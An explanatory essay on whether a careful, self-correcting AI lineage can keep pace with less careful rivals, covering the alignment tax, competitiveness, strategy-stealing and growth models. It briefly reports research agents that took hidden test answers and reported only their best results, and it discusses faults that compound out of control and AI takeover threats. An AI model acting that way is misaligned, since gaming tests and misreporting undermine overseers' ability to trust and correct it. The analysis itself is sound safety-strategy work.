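# Whether a careful, self-correcting AI lineage can stay competitive with less careful rivals

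## The argument that care loses the race

An AI lineage is a series of models from one developer in which each model helps to build the next. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, now use existing models to write code, run experiments and look for faults in the models that will follow. Before a new model goes to work on its successor, the developer can test its behaviour thoroughly and correct any problems it finds, or it can move on without doing so. Checking takes time and computing power and sometimes lowers performance, and a rival that checks less loses less of all three. According to a common argument, no careful developer can accept these losses model after model and stay competitive.

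### How developers make a frontier model

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and code. This can occupy large clusters of chips for weeks or months. The resulting network has absorbed a lot of information but has no settled way of behaving. Reinforcement learning establishes one. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and an algorithm changes the network to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Scores may come from people, other models or automatic checks such as software tests. Staff test the model for skills and misbehaviour before deploying it.

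These stages include many smaller jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how AI is changing its research, describes researchers designing an improvement, writing evaluations, building the infrastructure to try the idea at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merging the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure in any of these jobs can delay the rest.

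A generation is one step in a lineage, from the start of work on a model to its use inside the company to build its successor. That internal use may come long before a public release, or without one. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that its staff were already using unreleased models in their research.

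Alignment is the degree to which a model acts as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Capability is how much the model can do. A model can be capable without being aligned because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, and the score only approximates what people want. Typical failures are sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the truth), deception, and reward hacking (getting the score without doing the task). In a report on models that do alignment research, Anthropic describes agents from its own work, running on its model Claude, that took hidden test answers from a remote server and reported only their best results. Such a fault in a chatbot misleads one user, but in a model that helps train its successor, it could distort the evidence the developer uses to judge the next generation.

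### How much of the work models already do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, has the widest set of figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

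Claude is better at carrying out an experiment than at choosing one. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, acting as judge, could see how the session ended and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the same judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

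In September Anthropic added an index of automation, presented in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work stood at AL3 ("collaborates") or higher, and no measured area had reached full autonomy. The method calls for some caution. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, had Claude investigate how much AI contributed to them, and had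 another Claude model assign the levels.

OpenAI reports the same kind of figures. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, where an agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

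All these figures are self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. In May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, judged the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree about how much gains in individual output speed up overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement far lower, at about a fivefold acceleration of research labour, so a real fourfold gain would already be dramatic.

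The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. However, the scores come from Anthropic's own version of a capability index, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI speeds up the company's research and added that it is hard to say exactly how much. The claim that models now speed up model development seems well supported, but the size of the effect is much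 less certain.

### The hope of self-correction

A model that can do research on capabilities can also do research on alignment. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher. A lineage is self-correcting when each model helps to find and repair alignment faults in itself and in its successor. The hope is that a first model, if aligned well enough, will start a lineage in which these faults shrink with each generation.

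A toy calculation makes the condition clear. Let $e_n$ be the amount of misalignment in generation $n$, on whatever scale one likes. Some of it passes to the next model, repair removes some, and new training introduces fresh faults. Write $r$ for the factor by which old misalignment changes through inheritance and repair, and $d$ for the fresh amount:

$$e_{n+1} = r\,e_n + d$$

Misalignment settles at $d/(1-r)$ if $r$ is below 1 and grows without limit if $r$ is above 1. With $d = 1$ and a starting value of 10, $r = 0.5$ gives 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, approaching 2, while $r = 1.1$ gives 10, 12, 14.2, 16.6 and so on. Real faults do not lie on one scale, and $r$ may change from one generation to the next, most worryingly if better models become better at hiding their faults. Anthropic considers both outcomes possible. Models might find alignment solutions that people have not found, or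 today's rare faults might compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

Anthropic has tested the hopeful case on a small scale. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best one needed only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on a set of alignment tests. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72% of that gap.

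So a weaker model can do much of the repair on a stronger one, at least for faults that existing tests can detect. Anthropic did not check whether the improvement survives long reinforcement learning on other tasks, as it would need to in a lineage. The wider study covered ten kinds of alignment failure, and a monitor, itself a Claude model, found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents.

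Even in the favourable version of the calculation, misalignment never reaches zero, because each round of training adds $d$. Self-correction, if it works, therefore requires the developer to look for faults and repair them in every generation.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra time, compute, money or lost capability involved in getting an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described the idea in terms of time in a 2017 article titled *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. Machine-learning papers often use the term more narrowly, to mean the points a model loses on capability tests after alignment training.

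In a 2020 talk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between paying the alignment tax and reducing it, and the reference entry *Alignment tax* still organises the subject this way. Paying it means persuading individual developers to accept the tax or helping them coordinate so that they accept it together. Reducing it means either advancing algorithms that are easier to align ahead of the rest or making existing algorithms easier to align. How much the choice matters depends on the size of the tax, for which markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment eliminates all performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes.

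Raj reports that in a sample week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. This figure is only a partial measure of how much safety work burdens a developer, since safety research can take a lot of staff time without much computing power, and a delay may not show up in the figure at all. OpenAI was delayed in the summer of 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment after a security incident involving its own agents.

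### The six premises

A careful developer is one that tests and corrects each generation's alignment before using it to build the next, and accepts delay or lost capability to do so. The argument that such a developer must lose has six premises:

1. A lineage that falls behind loses what matters.
2. A cost paid in every generation widens the gap.
3. The cost does not shrink as models improve.
4. Care brings no offsetting gain in capability or sales.
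5. The careful developer cannot close the gap by imitation or cover it with an initial lead.
6. Rivals will skip the cost, and no agreement or law will stop them.

The growing gap comes from premises 2 and 3. A developer that spends an extra month on every generation is six months behind after six generations if nothing makes up the time. It may fall further behind if the rival's stronger models also speed up the rival's research. One reason to expect the delay to persist is that careful work depends partly on human judgement, which does not get faster when the models do. Anthropic already names human code review as a bottleneck.

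Premises 4 and 5 rule out ways a careful developer might make up the loss. The training that makes a model honest might also make it more useful, or customers might pay extra for a system they can trust, but under premise 4 neither effect is large enough. Premise 5 rules out making up the loss through methods learned from other developers or through a head start the careful developer may have. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The precaution makes sense only if a rival can use such information, and a careful developer that has fallen behind could in principle learn from the leader in the same way.

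That leaves a common rule, meaning a limit on speed or a safety requirement that binds every competing developer. If all of them comply, none falls behind by complying. Premise 6 is that no such rule will be adopted or, if one is, that it won't last. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that one laboratory could pause tomorrow, but that this would mainly change who is in front. A joint pause, it adds, gives each participant a strong reason to continue in secret, because whoever does so could inherit the lead.

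In Christiano's terms, premise 3 rules out reducing the tax over time, and premise 6 rules out getting everyone to bear it. The careful developer must then bear it alone, and the remaining premises are meant to show that it cannot do so for long.

The argument concludes that a careful developer either keeps its checks and is displaced by rivals, or keeps its place by giving up the checks. The second outcome can happen without any single decision to abandon them. The company might shorten one test because a competitor has just released a model, then narrow another, until the lineage is careful in name only. The two outcomes are very different for the developer but much the same for everyone else, because in both cases the most capable models come from developers that did not stop to correct them.

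The premises need different kinds of test. Premise 1 is largely conceptual. A lineage could lose first place, enough revenue to fund its next model, or a voice in how governments regulate AI, and someone has to specify which of these losses matters before data can show that it has happened. Premise 2 is also conceptual, but mathematical. Whether the gap widens follows from how one measures it and how one assumes capabilities grow, and observation supplies only the inputs. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are empirical and can be tested directly against evidence on alignment costs, customers and the spread of methods. Premise 6 is mixed. Researchers can use game theory to work out what competitors would do given certain payoffs, but whether real developers face those payoffs, and whether governments will change them, are empirical questions.

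## What it means to stay competitive

Premise 1 of the argument is that a lineage that falls behind loses what matters. A model can be behind its rival because it is weaker, more expensive, or released later, and a developer may suffer badly from one of these and hardly at all from another. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives each a name.

### Performance, cost and date

A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks at least as well as competing systems. It is cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or run than they do. It is date-competitive to the extent that its developer can create it sooner than the competition, or not much later.

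A careful lineage could have any two of these and lack the third. Suppose a developer trains its models to avoid large effects on the world, which researchers call impact regularisation. Kokotajlo guessed that this would add little cost and not much delay. But a head of state would get little strategic help from an adviser that avoids large effects, so the lineage would lack performance in that market.

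Another developer might keep all of its model's skills and release it on the same day as its rival's, but have a second model check every answer before the customer sees it. If the checker is as large as the model it checks, each answer costs roughly twice as much to produce, so this lineage is uncompetitive only on cost.

Kokotajlo's example of a lineage that lacks only date-competitiveness is value learning, which means training a state-of-the-art system to have human values. He expected the result to be very capable and fairly cheap but late, because the training is hard to get right. He offered all these ratings as quick guesses.

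The argument about lineages is mostly about timing, because checking takes time. But a developer has some choice about how to be less competitive. It can avoid some of the delay by spending more money on computing power and running its checks in parallel, or it can release a less capable model on time, with the riskiest skills removed. Accepting the delay also makes a developer look weaker on any given day. If its lineage reaches each capability level four months after the rival's, a customer who compares the two today will find that its current model only matches the rival's model from four months ago.

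### How much the first arrival takes

How much a delay matters depends on the contest. In a scenario that Kokotajlo calls "FOOM", a system inside one laboratory reaches a level at which its performance rises and its costs fall very rapidly, giving whoever controls it a decisive advantage. In this scenario, a competing project that is building a system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it needs 100 days longer.

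The same 100 days hardly matter in his "gradual economic takeover", where AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades and nobody holds most of the power. The designs that combine good performance with low cost win there, regardless of when they arrived. He also describes a "final conflict", in which several factions scheme against each other for almost a decade and clever strategy beats greater wealth. Each faction wants the most capable AI advisers and will accept a high price, so performance decides which designs win.

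Whether the careful lineage has stayed competitive also depends on which of three standards is used. A developer leads if it has the most capable model. It stays close if it keeps enough customers to pay for its next model and enough standing that governments and other developers listen to it. It merely survives if it remains in business, perhaps in a niche, without either.

A toy calculation shows how one delay can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose two developers make equally good products and the careful one arrives 100 days late. The first arrival permanently takes a share $w$ of the market, and the two developers split the rest equally, which leaves the careful one with $(1-w)/2$. Suppose also that a developer needs 20% of the market to fund another frontier model and 2% to stay in business. (All these numbers are invented.)

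| Share the first arrival keeps ($w$) | Careful developer's share | Leads? | Stays close? | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| 98% | 1% | No | No | No |

The FOOM scenario and any formal race model in which the first finisher takes the whole prize are at the bottom of the table or below it. The gradual takeover is at the top.

Premise 1 is therefore close to trivial if staying competitive means leading, because a developer that is behind is by definition not leading. On the other two standards, the premise holds only if arriving early secures a large part of the gains. Which standard matters depends on the developer's goal. A developer can spread its safety methods or influence regulation from second place, but if it wants the most capable system in the world to be aligned, it must either lead or persuade the leader to be careful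 too.

Kokotajlo suggests that a careful developer should hope for a contest that is neither very slow nor very fast. In a slow contest, many designs appear, and small differences in cost and performance have time to outweigh luck. A competitor that gives up something people value for a slight gain in efficiency could then gradually displace those that keep it. In a very fast contest, nobody has time to align anything. He also thinks it plausible that such sacrifices bring only small gains, which would be decisive only if competition were extremely intense.

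### The strategy-stealing assumption

Is there any reason to expect aligned systems to hold their ground in a long contest? Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, examined one. The example that Christiano opens with has unaligned AI in control of 1% of the world's resources and humans in control of 99%. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources.
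2. Each group gains influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does, by copying its strategy if necessary.
3. There are now 100 parties with equal resources and equally good strategies, so each can expect to end up with an equal share.
4. The humans together can expect to keep 99%.

Step 2 contains the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can use it for many purposes, as with money or computing power. Humans need flexible influence because they have not settled what they ultimately want. The word "stealing" comes from game theory, where it means using an opponent's own strategy.

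Step 3 relies on a symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and the rules divide one unit of shares among the players. The game is symmetric if swapping players along with their actions swaps their shares in the same way, so that no player has a built-in advantage. Suppose a coalition in such a game contains at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, for some whole number $k$ greater than 1, and knows its opponents' policy for choosing actions. Taylor proved that the coalition can secure an expected share of at least $(k-1)/k$.

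The proof is short. Let there be $m$ opponents. The coalition forms $k-1$ separate groups of $m$ players each, and any players left over do as they like. Each group independently chooses its actions by the opponents' policy. By symmetry, each group then has the same expected share as the opponents, which we can call $s$. These $k$ equal shares cannot add up to more than the whole, so

$$ks \le 1, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad s \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

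The coalition gets everything else. With $k = 100$, a coalition of 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the shares.

This guarantee is weaker than it may look. A coalition of three players out of five has 60% of the players, but the theorem, with $k = 2$, guarantees it only half of the shares, and in some games it can get no more. Suppose five players start with a dollar each and choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money equally. If two allies always choose one red and one blue, the other three do best by splitting two against one, which leaves them with \$2.50 of the \$5.

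A minority has no guarantee at all. In a game Taylor constructed to show this, only the players who choose the most popular action share the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a randomly chosen action, so outsiders can only guess it. With 100 possible actions, the outsiders together can expect at most 1% of the prize, even if they are nearly half of the players.

Taylor also points out that copying a rival is difficult in the real world, because the best way to gain resources depends on one's situation. One has to copy the rival's method, rather than its exact actions, for turning its situation into resources, and it is not obvious how to infer that method from what the rival does.

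### What an aligned system cannot copy

The assumption of symmetry fails if an aligned AI is worse at thinking than an unaligned one with the same resources, so an alignment tax violates it. Even without the tax, an aligned system would still be working for people who make mistakes and do not yet know what they want, while a system with one fixed goal can start pursuing it immediately.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, and so do worse than one that plans for the long term with superhuman skill. One such mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which makes the strategy very hard for people to copy.

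Christiano replied that an AI could defer to people without taking narrow orders from them. He had in mind a wish more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than "start a car company". The AI would judge which resources are worth having, with as much knowledge as any unaligned rival, and its users could decide later what to do with them. Wei Dai objected that Christiano seemed to mean narrow wishes when he argued that his approach was safe and much broader ones when he argued that it was competitive. Christiano answered that he meant what users would prefer on reflection, and that the narrow examples in his earlier writing described components of the training process, not the AI that people would deploy.

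Christiano seems right that an AI can accumulate money for its owner without knowing what the owner will buy. But it has to predict judgements the owner has not yet made, and sometimes act on them before the owner can check. A developer would have to solve much of the alignment problem before it could trust its AI to do this. Until then, it has to keep asking people, which takes time. Christiano added that the assumption could also fail if people give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

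Threats are also hard to copy. An unaligned system might threaten to release a pathogen that would kill people and leave computers running. An aligned system protecting those people cannot make an equivalent threat, because its opponent has no population to lose. War and famine are lopsided in the same way, so a party willing to cause them has strategies its opponents cannot use.

### When the values themselves are a handicap

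The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates three ways that good values could lose a competition, each of which calls for a different remedy. The first is an alignment tax, which comes from the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the intended goal at all. Technical research can reduce it. The second is negative-sum conflict, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would. For example, two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to agree to limits, even if those are hard to enforce. The third, deeper problem is a disadvantage that comes from the content of the values. This disadvantage would remain even if there were no alignment tax and the competitors had agreed to avoid all negative-sum conflict.

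His hard case is a "locust-like" value system, which aims only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. The stock example of a misaligned AI, which wants to fill the universe with paperclips, needs resources to make them, so it has a reason to join a treaty against wasting resources. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Rivals who want to use that galaxy cannot copy the strategy without destroying what they are competing for. They cannot negotiate either, because the locust values fast consumption itself.

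Nobody knows how large this advantage would be. A civilisation with better values could also expand at close to full speed and enjoy its resources later. If the first to reach a galaxy can defend it with few resources, a slightly slower civilisation may lose little. One can imagine a rival with some edge over almost any set of good values, but someone or something still has to bring that rival into existence. Carlsmith admits that picking the rival in this way is a bit of a cheat. His remedy is to stop locust-like values from arising or becoming powerful, but he also finds the amount of control this might require frightening.

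Some of the other handicaps on his list are more familiar. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies than one willing to do both. An agent that does not care what its successors value can skip the work of checking their values. The last case closely resembles the argument about AI lineages, because a careful developer must check in every generation that the next model has the intended aims. An indifferent rival can try any design that looks powerful, which helps it most when designs are so new that nobody knows how to check them.

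The indifferent rival may not gain anything by getting ahead. Its successors may become very powerful, but they won't necessarily serve the company that built them. A company that wanted profit or influence over the future could build the most powerful AI and still not get what it wanted.

### Whether competition can favour cooperation

Carlsmith worries that competition gradually eliminates whatever does not help anyone win. Beren Millidge questioned the extent of this effect in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. An organism has limited energy, so it cannot be best at everything. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising in countering it, which reduces its advantage.

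Millidge argues that people's kindness to each other also came out of competition. A group that cooperates is stronger than the same individuals fighting alone, and it holds together better if its members punish cheats. Evolution could therefore favour affection as well as anger at those who break the rules. He suggests that a society of competing AIs might develop something similar.

He expects this only where the agents have roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, and repeated dealings in which they remember who cheated. They must also be able to communicate. Their ability to calculate must be limited too, because that makes a rule such as "do not steal" more practical than working out each time whether stealing would benefit them.

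AIs might meet some of these conditions better than people do, since they could inspect each other's code and exchange information directly, but they might fail others. A system much stronger than its neighbours needs partners less, although, as Millidge notes, it could be stronger than any one of them without being stronger than all of them together. A system with enough computing power to find the best moment to betray its partners may also have no use for a rule against betrayal.

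The critics who replied to the talk mostly doubted that such cooperation would be worth much to people. One compared it to cooperation between companies, which have reputations and keep agreements, but which he does not value for their own sake. He wrote that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another distinguished friendship from cooperation for advantage, in which a partner will turn on its allies as soon as the advantage disappears. A third pointed to other species, which are much weaker than humans and have not done well out of human cooperation. Millidge largely conceded the point, answering that competition can produce goodness but does not always do so, and that the cooperation it encourages need not include humans.

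That concession matters a great deal for a future in which AIs deal mainly with each other, but less for today's laboratories, which people still run. The leading laboratories deal with the same customers, suppliers and governments year after year, and each can remember what the others did. Millidge's conditions fit them fairly well, at least until one laboratory's models speed up its research so much that the others are no longer its rough equals.

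### Laboratories now and the far future

Locust-like values are a concern for the far future, if at all. The people who run an AI company may want growth very badly, but they want it as a means to something else, and a catastrophe would hurt them too, so they have a reason to negotiate that a locust lacks. An AI would need far more independence and resources to threaten humanity on its own behalf than a laboratory needs to win customers from a competitor. This danger could arrive much sooner than a contest over galaxies, but it differs from how laboratories compete today.

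The alignment tax already affects AI laboratories, and so does the time people take to decide what they want and to check what a model has done. Negative-sum conflict may affect them too. If every laboratory would prefer to go more slowly but none will do so alone, they are like two countries that keep oversized arsenals because neither will make cuts alone, and a common rule would help them all.

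The strategy-stealing assumption is of very little use to a single careful developer. Taylor's theorem could help a coalition of careful developers that held most of the world's AI resources, if its members could use their rivals' methods as efficiently as the rivals do. A lone developer with a fifth of those resources has no guarantee of keeping that share.

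## How a cost paid in every generation adds up

Premise 2 of the argument is that a careful developer who gives something up in every generation falls further and further behind less careful rivals. Whether this happens depends on whether the developer gives up some of the finished product's usefulness, some of the ability that the next model builds on, or time. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless they come with a source.

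### Lost capability and lost time

A level cost makes each model somewhat weaker without affecting the next one. Suppose a developer adds a filter to its public chatbot that blocks dangerous requests along with a few harmless ones, making the product 3% less useful. The developer's own researchers work with the unfiltered model, so the next model is as good as it would have been without the filter. The product is still only 3% behind in the tenth generation, so Premise 2 is false for level costs.

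A carried cost passes to the next model and multiplies. Suppose the developer drops a training method because it encourages reward hacking, and the resulting model is 3% less capable. If every successor inherits the accumulated loss and adds 3% of its own, then after ten generations the lineage has

$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74,$$

or about 74% of the capability it would otherwise have had. A loss of 1% per generation would leave 90%, and a loss of 10% only 35%.

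A safety measure that weakens one model can also slow work on the next, depending on who uses the weakened model and which skills it loses. A model that has lost its knowledge of dangerous pathogens can probably still write training code, but one that has become a worse programmer will be less help in building its successor. As models do more of the research, more of these losses are likely to carry over to later generations.

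A developer with a longer cycle eventually falls whole generations behind. If the rival needs four months for each generation and the careful developer needs five, the rival has completed five generations after 20 months and the careful developer four. After 40 months, the rival has completed ten and the careful developer eight. The careful developer finishes its tenth generation in month 50, so by then its calendar lag (the delay in reaching a level its rival has already reached) is ten months.

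The capability lost to this delay depends on how much each generation adds. If each model is 1.5 times as capable as the last, the rival's model is 1.5 times as capable as the careful developer's after 20 months and 2.25 times as capable after 40. At that pace, losing 3% of capability is equivalent to a delay of only about nine days. A developer that cares only about capability should therefore usually accept a slightly weaker model rather than spend an extra month on it.

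### Adding research feedback

So far each generation has improved on the last by the same proportion. With research feedback, more capable models also change the speed of research. A simple equation for this is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{1+b}.$$

Here $A$ is capability, $t$ is time in months, and $k$ sets the initial pace. As models improve, the percentage growth rate falls if $b$ is negative, stays the same if $b$ is zero, and rises if $b$ is positive. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that improves AI, describes equations of this form as a common way to model the process.

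Let both lineages start at $A = 1$ with $k = 1/24$ a month for the rival. The careful lineage has $0.8k$, because it needs five months for research that its rival does in four. The rival's capability after $t$ months is then

- $1 + t/24$ if $b = -1$, which is growth by equal amounts;
- $e^{t/24}$ if $b = 0$, which is exponential growth;
- $24/(24 - t)$ if $b = 1$, which is faster than exponential.

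To get the careful lineage's capability, replace $t$ with $0.8t$. It passes through exactly the same stages as its rival, at 80% of the speed. For $b = 1$ this gives:

| Month | Rival | Careful lineage | Capability ratio | Month when the careful lineage reaches the rival's level | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 15 | 3 months |
| 20 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 25 | 5 months |
| 23 | 24 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 28.75 | 5.75 months |

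The rival's curve goes to infinity at month 24 and the careful lineage's at month 30, so the lag never exceeds six months. But the capability ratio, which is the rival's capability divided by the careful lineage's on the same date, grows without limit as month 24 approaches. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some constraint that the equation leaves out would take over before month 24, and the numbers are meaningful only until then.

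### One lag, three different gaps

One might expect the strong feedback to be what keeps the lag short, but at month 23 the lag is the same in all three cases:

| $b$ | Rival at month 23 | Careful lineage at month 23 | Capability ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.96 | 1.77 | 1.1 | 5.75 months |
| 0 | 2.61 | 2.15 | 1.2 | 5.75 months |
| 1 | 24 | 4.29 | 5.6 | 5.75 months |

The careful lineage takes $t/0.8$, or $1.25t$, months to reach a level that the rival reaches in month $t$. The lag is therefore always a quarter of the rival's time, whatever $b$ is. $b$ determines how much progress fits into those months.

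With $b = 1$ the rival's entire climb takes 24 months, so the lag cannot exceed a quarter of that, or six months. But growth is so fast near the end that the rival doubles its capability between month 22 and month 23 alone, and a lineage almost six months behind has not yet reached that stage.

With $b = -1$, capability grows without limit. After ten years the careful lineage is two and a half years behind, and the lag keeps growing. But each month adds only 1/24 to a growing total, so the missing months matter less and less. At ten years the rival's capability is 6 and the careful lineage's is 5, and the ratio can never exceed 1.25. With exponential growth ($b = 0$), both the lag and the ratio keep growing. After ten years the lag is again two and a half years, but the rival is 2.7 times as capable.

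Feedback can also magnify a delay that happens only once. If a developer pauses for a month and then goes exactly as fast as its rival, it stays one month behind. With $b = 1$, the resulting gap in capability is 8% at month 12 and a factor of two at month 23. Forethought gives this as a reason to worry about self-improving AI, since a wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind makes it more likely that the winner takes everything.

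A calendar lag also has the practical advantage that, unlike a ratio, it does not depend on the units of capability. Chess ratings show why this matters. Forethought points out that the standard Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. A program whose Elo rises by equal amounts each year is therefore growing exponentially stronger, and the same history can look like $b = -1$ on one scale and $b = 0$ on the other. A ratio is informative only if the scale counts something real, such as how much computing power a task requires or how many researchers a model can replace.

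### Which measure matters to whom

A developer that wants to lead fails if it lags at all. The capability ratio still matters, because it affects how much the winner can do with its lead.

For a developer that only wants to stay close, the ratio is usually the better guide, because customers compare the models on sale today. But the ratio should be measured in the skills that customers pay for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. Feedback could accelerate narrow skills, such as optimising code against an automatic test, while broad ones improve at an ordinary pace. A careful developer might then fall far behind on research benchmarks but lose few customers.

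Mere survival depends less on either measure. In the example with $b = 1$, the careful lineage is more than four times as capable at month 23 as it was at the start. If it was useful enough to sell at the start, it may still have a niche at month 23, unless the rival's model does the same work more cheaply.

The lag is how long the leader would have to pause for the careful lineage to catch up, and it is the more useful measure for anyone negotiating a common rule. At month 23 the rival is 5.6 times as capable, but a pause of less than six months would close the gap. The capability ratio would matter more to a government that wants the careful developer's models to detect or resist misbehaviour by the rival's models.

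### When the lag has no limit

The six-month limit depends on each round of improvement being shorter than the last. Forethought objects that the equation treats progress as continuous, when a new model cannot help with research until someone has built it. If each round has a minimum length, capability may still grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite by any date.

The lag then has no limit either. Suppose each model's capability is its predecessor's plus the square of its predecessor's, so that the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If the rival takes four months per generation and the careful lineage takes five, the rival completes its fifth generation at month 20, when the careful lineage has completed only its fourth. The rival is then about 1,800 times as capable. The lag is five months and grows by another month with every generation, so the careful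 developer is worse off in both capability and time.

A thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, retold by Forethought, shows how a careful lineage's lag can stay bounded. AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The next takes one, because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. If this continues, all the doublings together take four years. A careful lineage that needs 25% longer for each doubling takes five years and is never more than a year behind. If its checks instead add a month to every doubling, its lag grows without limit, so it matters whether review can speed up along with everything else.

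Growth in computing power helps the careful developer. The examples have kept $k$ constant, but developers buy more chips and hire more staff every year. If $k$ triples annually for both lineages, and the careful one's is always 80% of its rival's, the careful lineage reaches each level at most 2.4 months after its rival, whatever $b$ is. This is because effort that triples every year takes only 2.4 months to grow from 80% of the rival's current level to 100% of it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has a related result, in which halving the share of compute spent on research delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1.

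So a handicap in every generation need not produce a growing lag. When $b$ is negative, the capability ratio also stabilizes, so premise 2 is false on both measures. But this holds only if the careful developer's inputs grow as fast as its rival's. Cunningham and colleagues include a second feedback loop in their model, in which better AI systems bring in more money, which buys more compute and data. If the careful developer loses sales or investment because it is behind, its inputs grow more slowly and the lag starts to widen again.

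### How strong the feedback is

The sign of $b$ therefore matters a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues have made perhaps the most explicit attempt to estimate it. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. They ask how much faster efficiency would improve if it were already 1% higher, with the number of researchers and compute held fixed. If the answer is more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself, and if it is less, progress without new inputs gradually fades. The 1% threshold corresponds to $b = 0$ in the equation above.

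To estimate this, they multiply three numbers:

1. The return to research is about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The effect of capability on research is how much more effective research effort becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Call this $x$.
3. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5 index points for every 2.7-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

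For progress to sustain its own acceleration, $1 \times x \times 6.5$ must exceed 1, so $x$ must be more than about 0.15. This means each extra index point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

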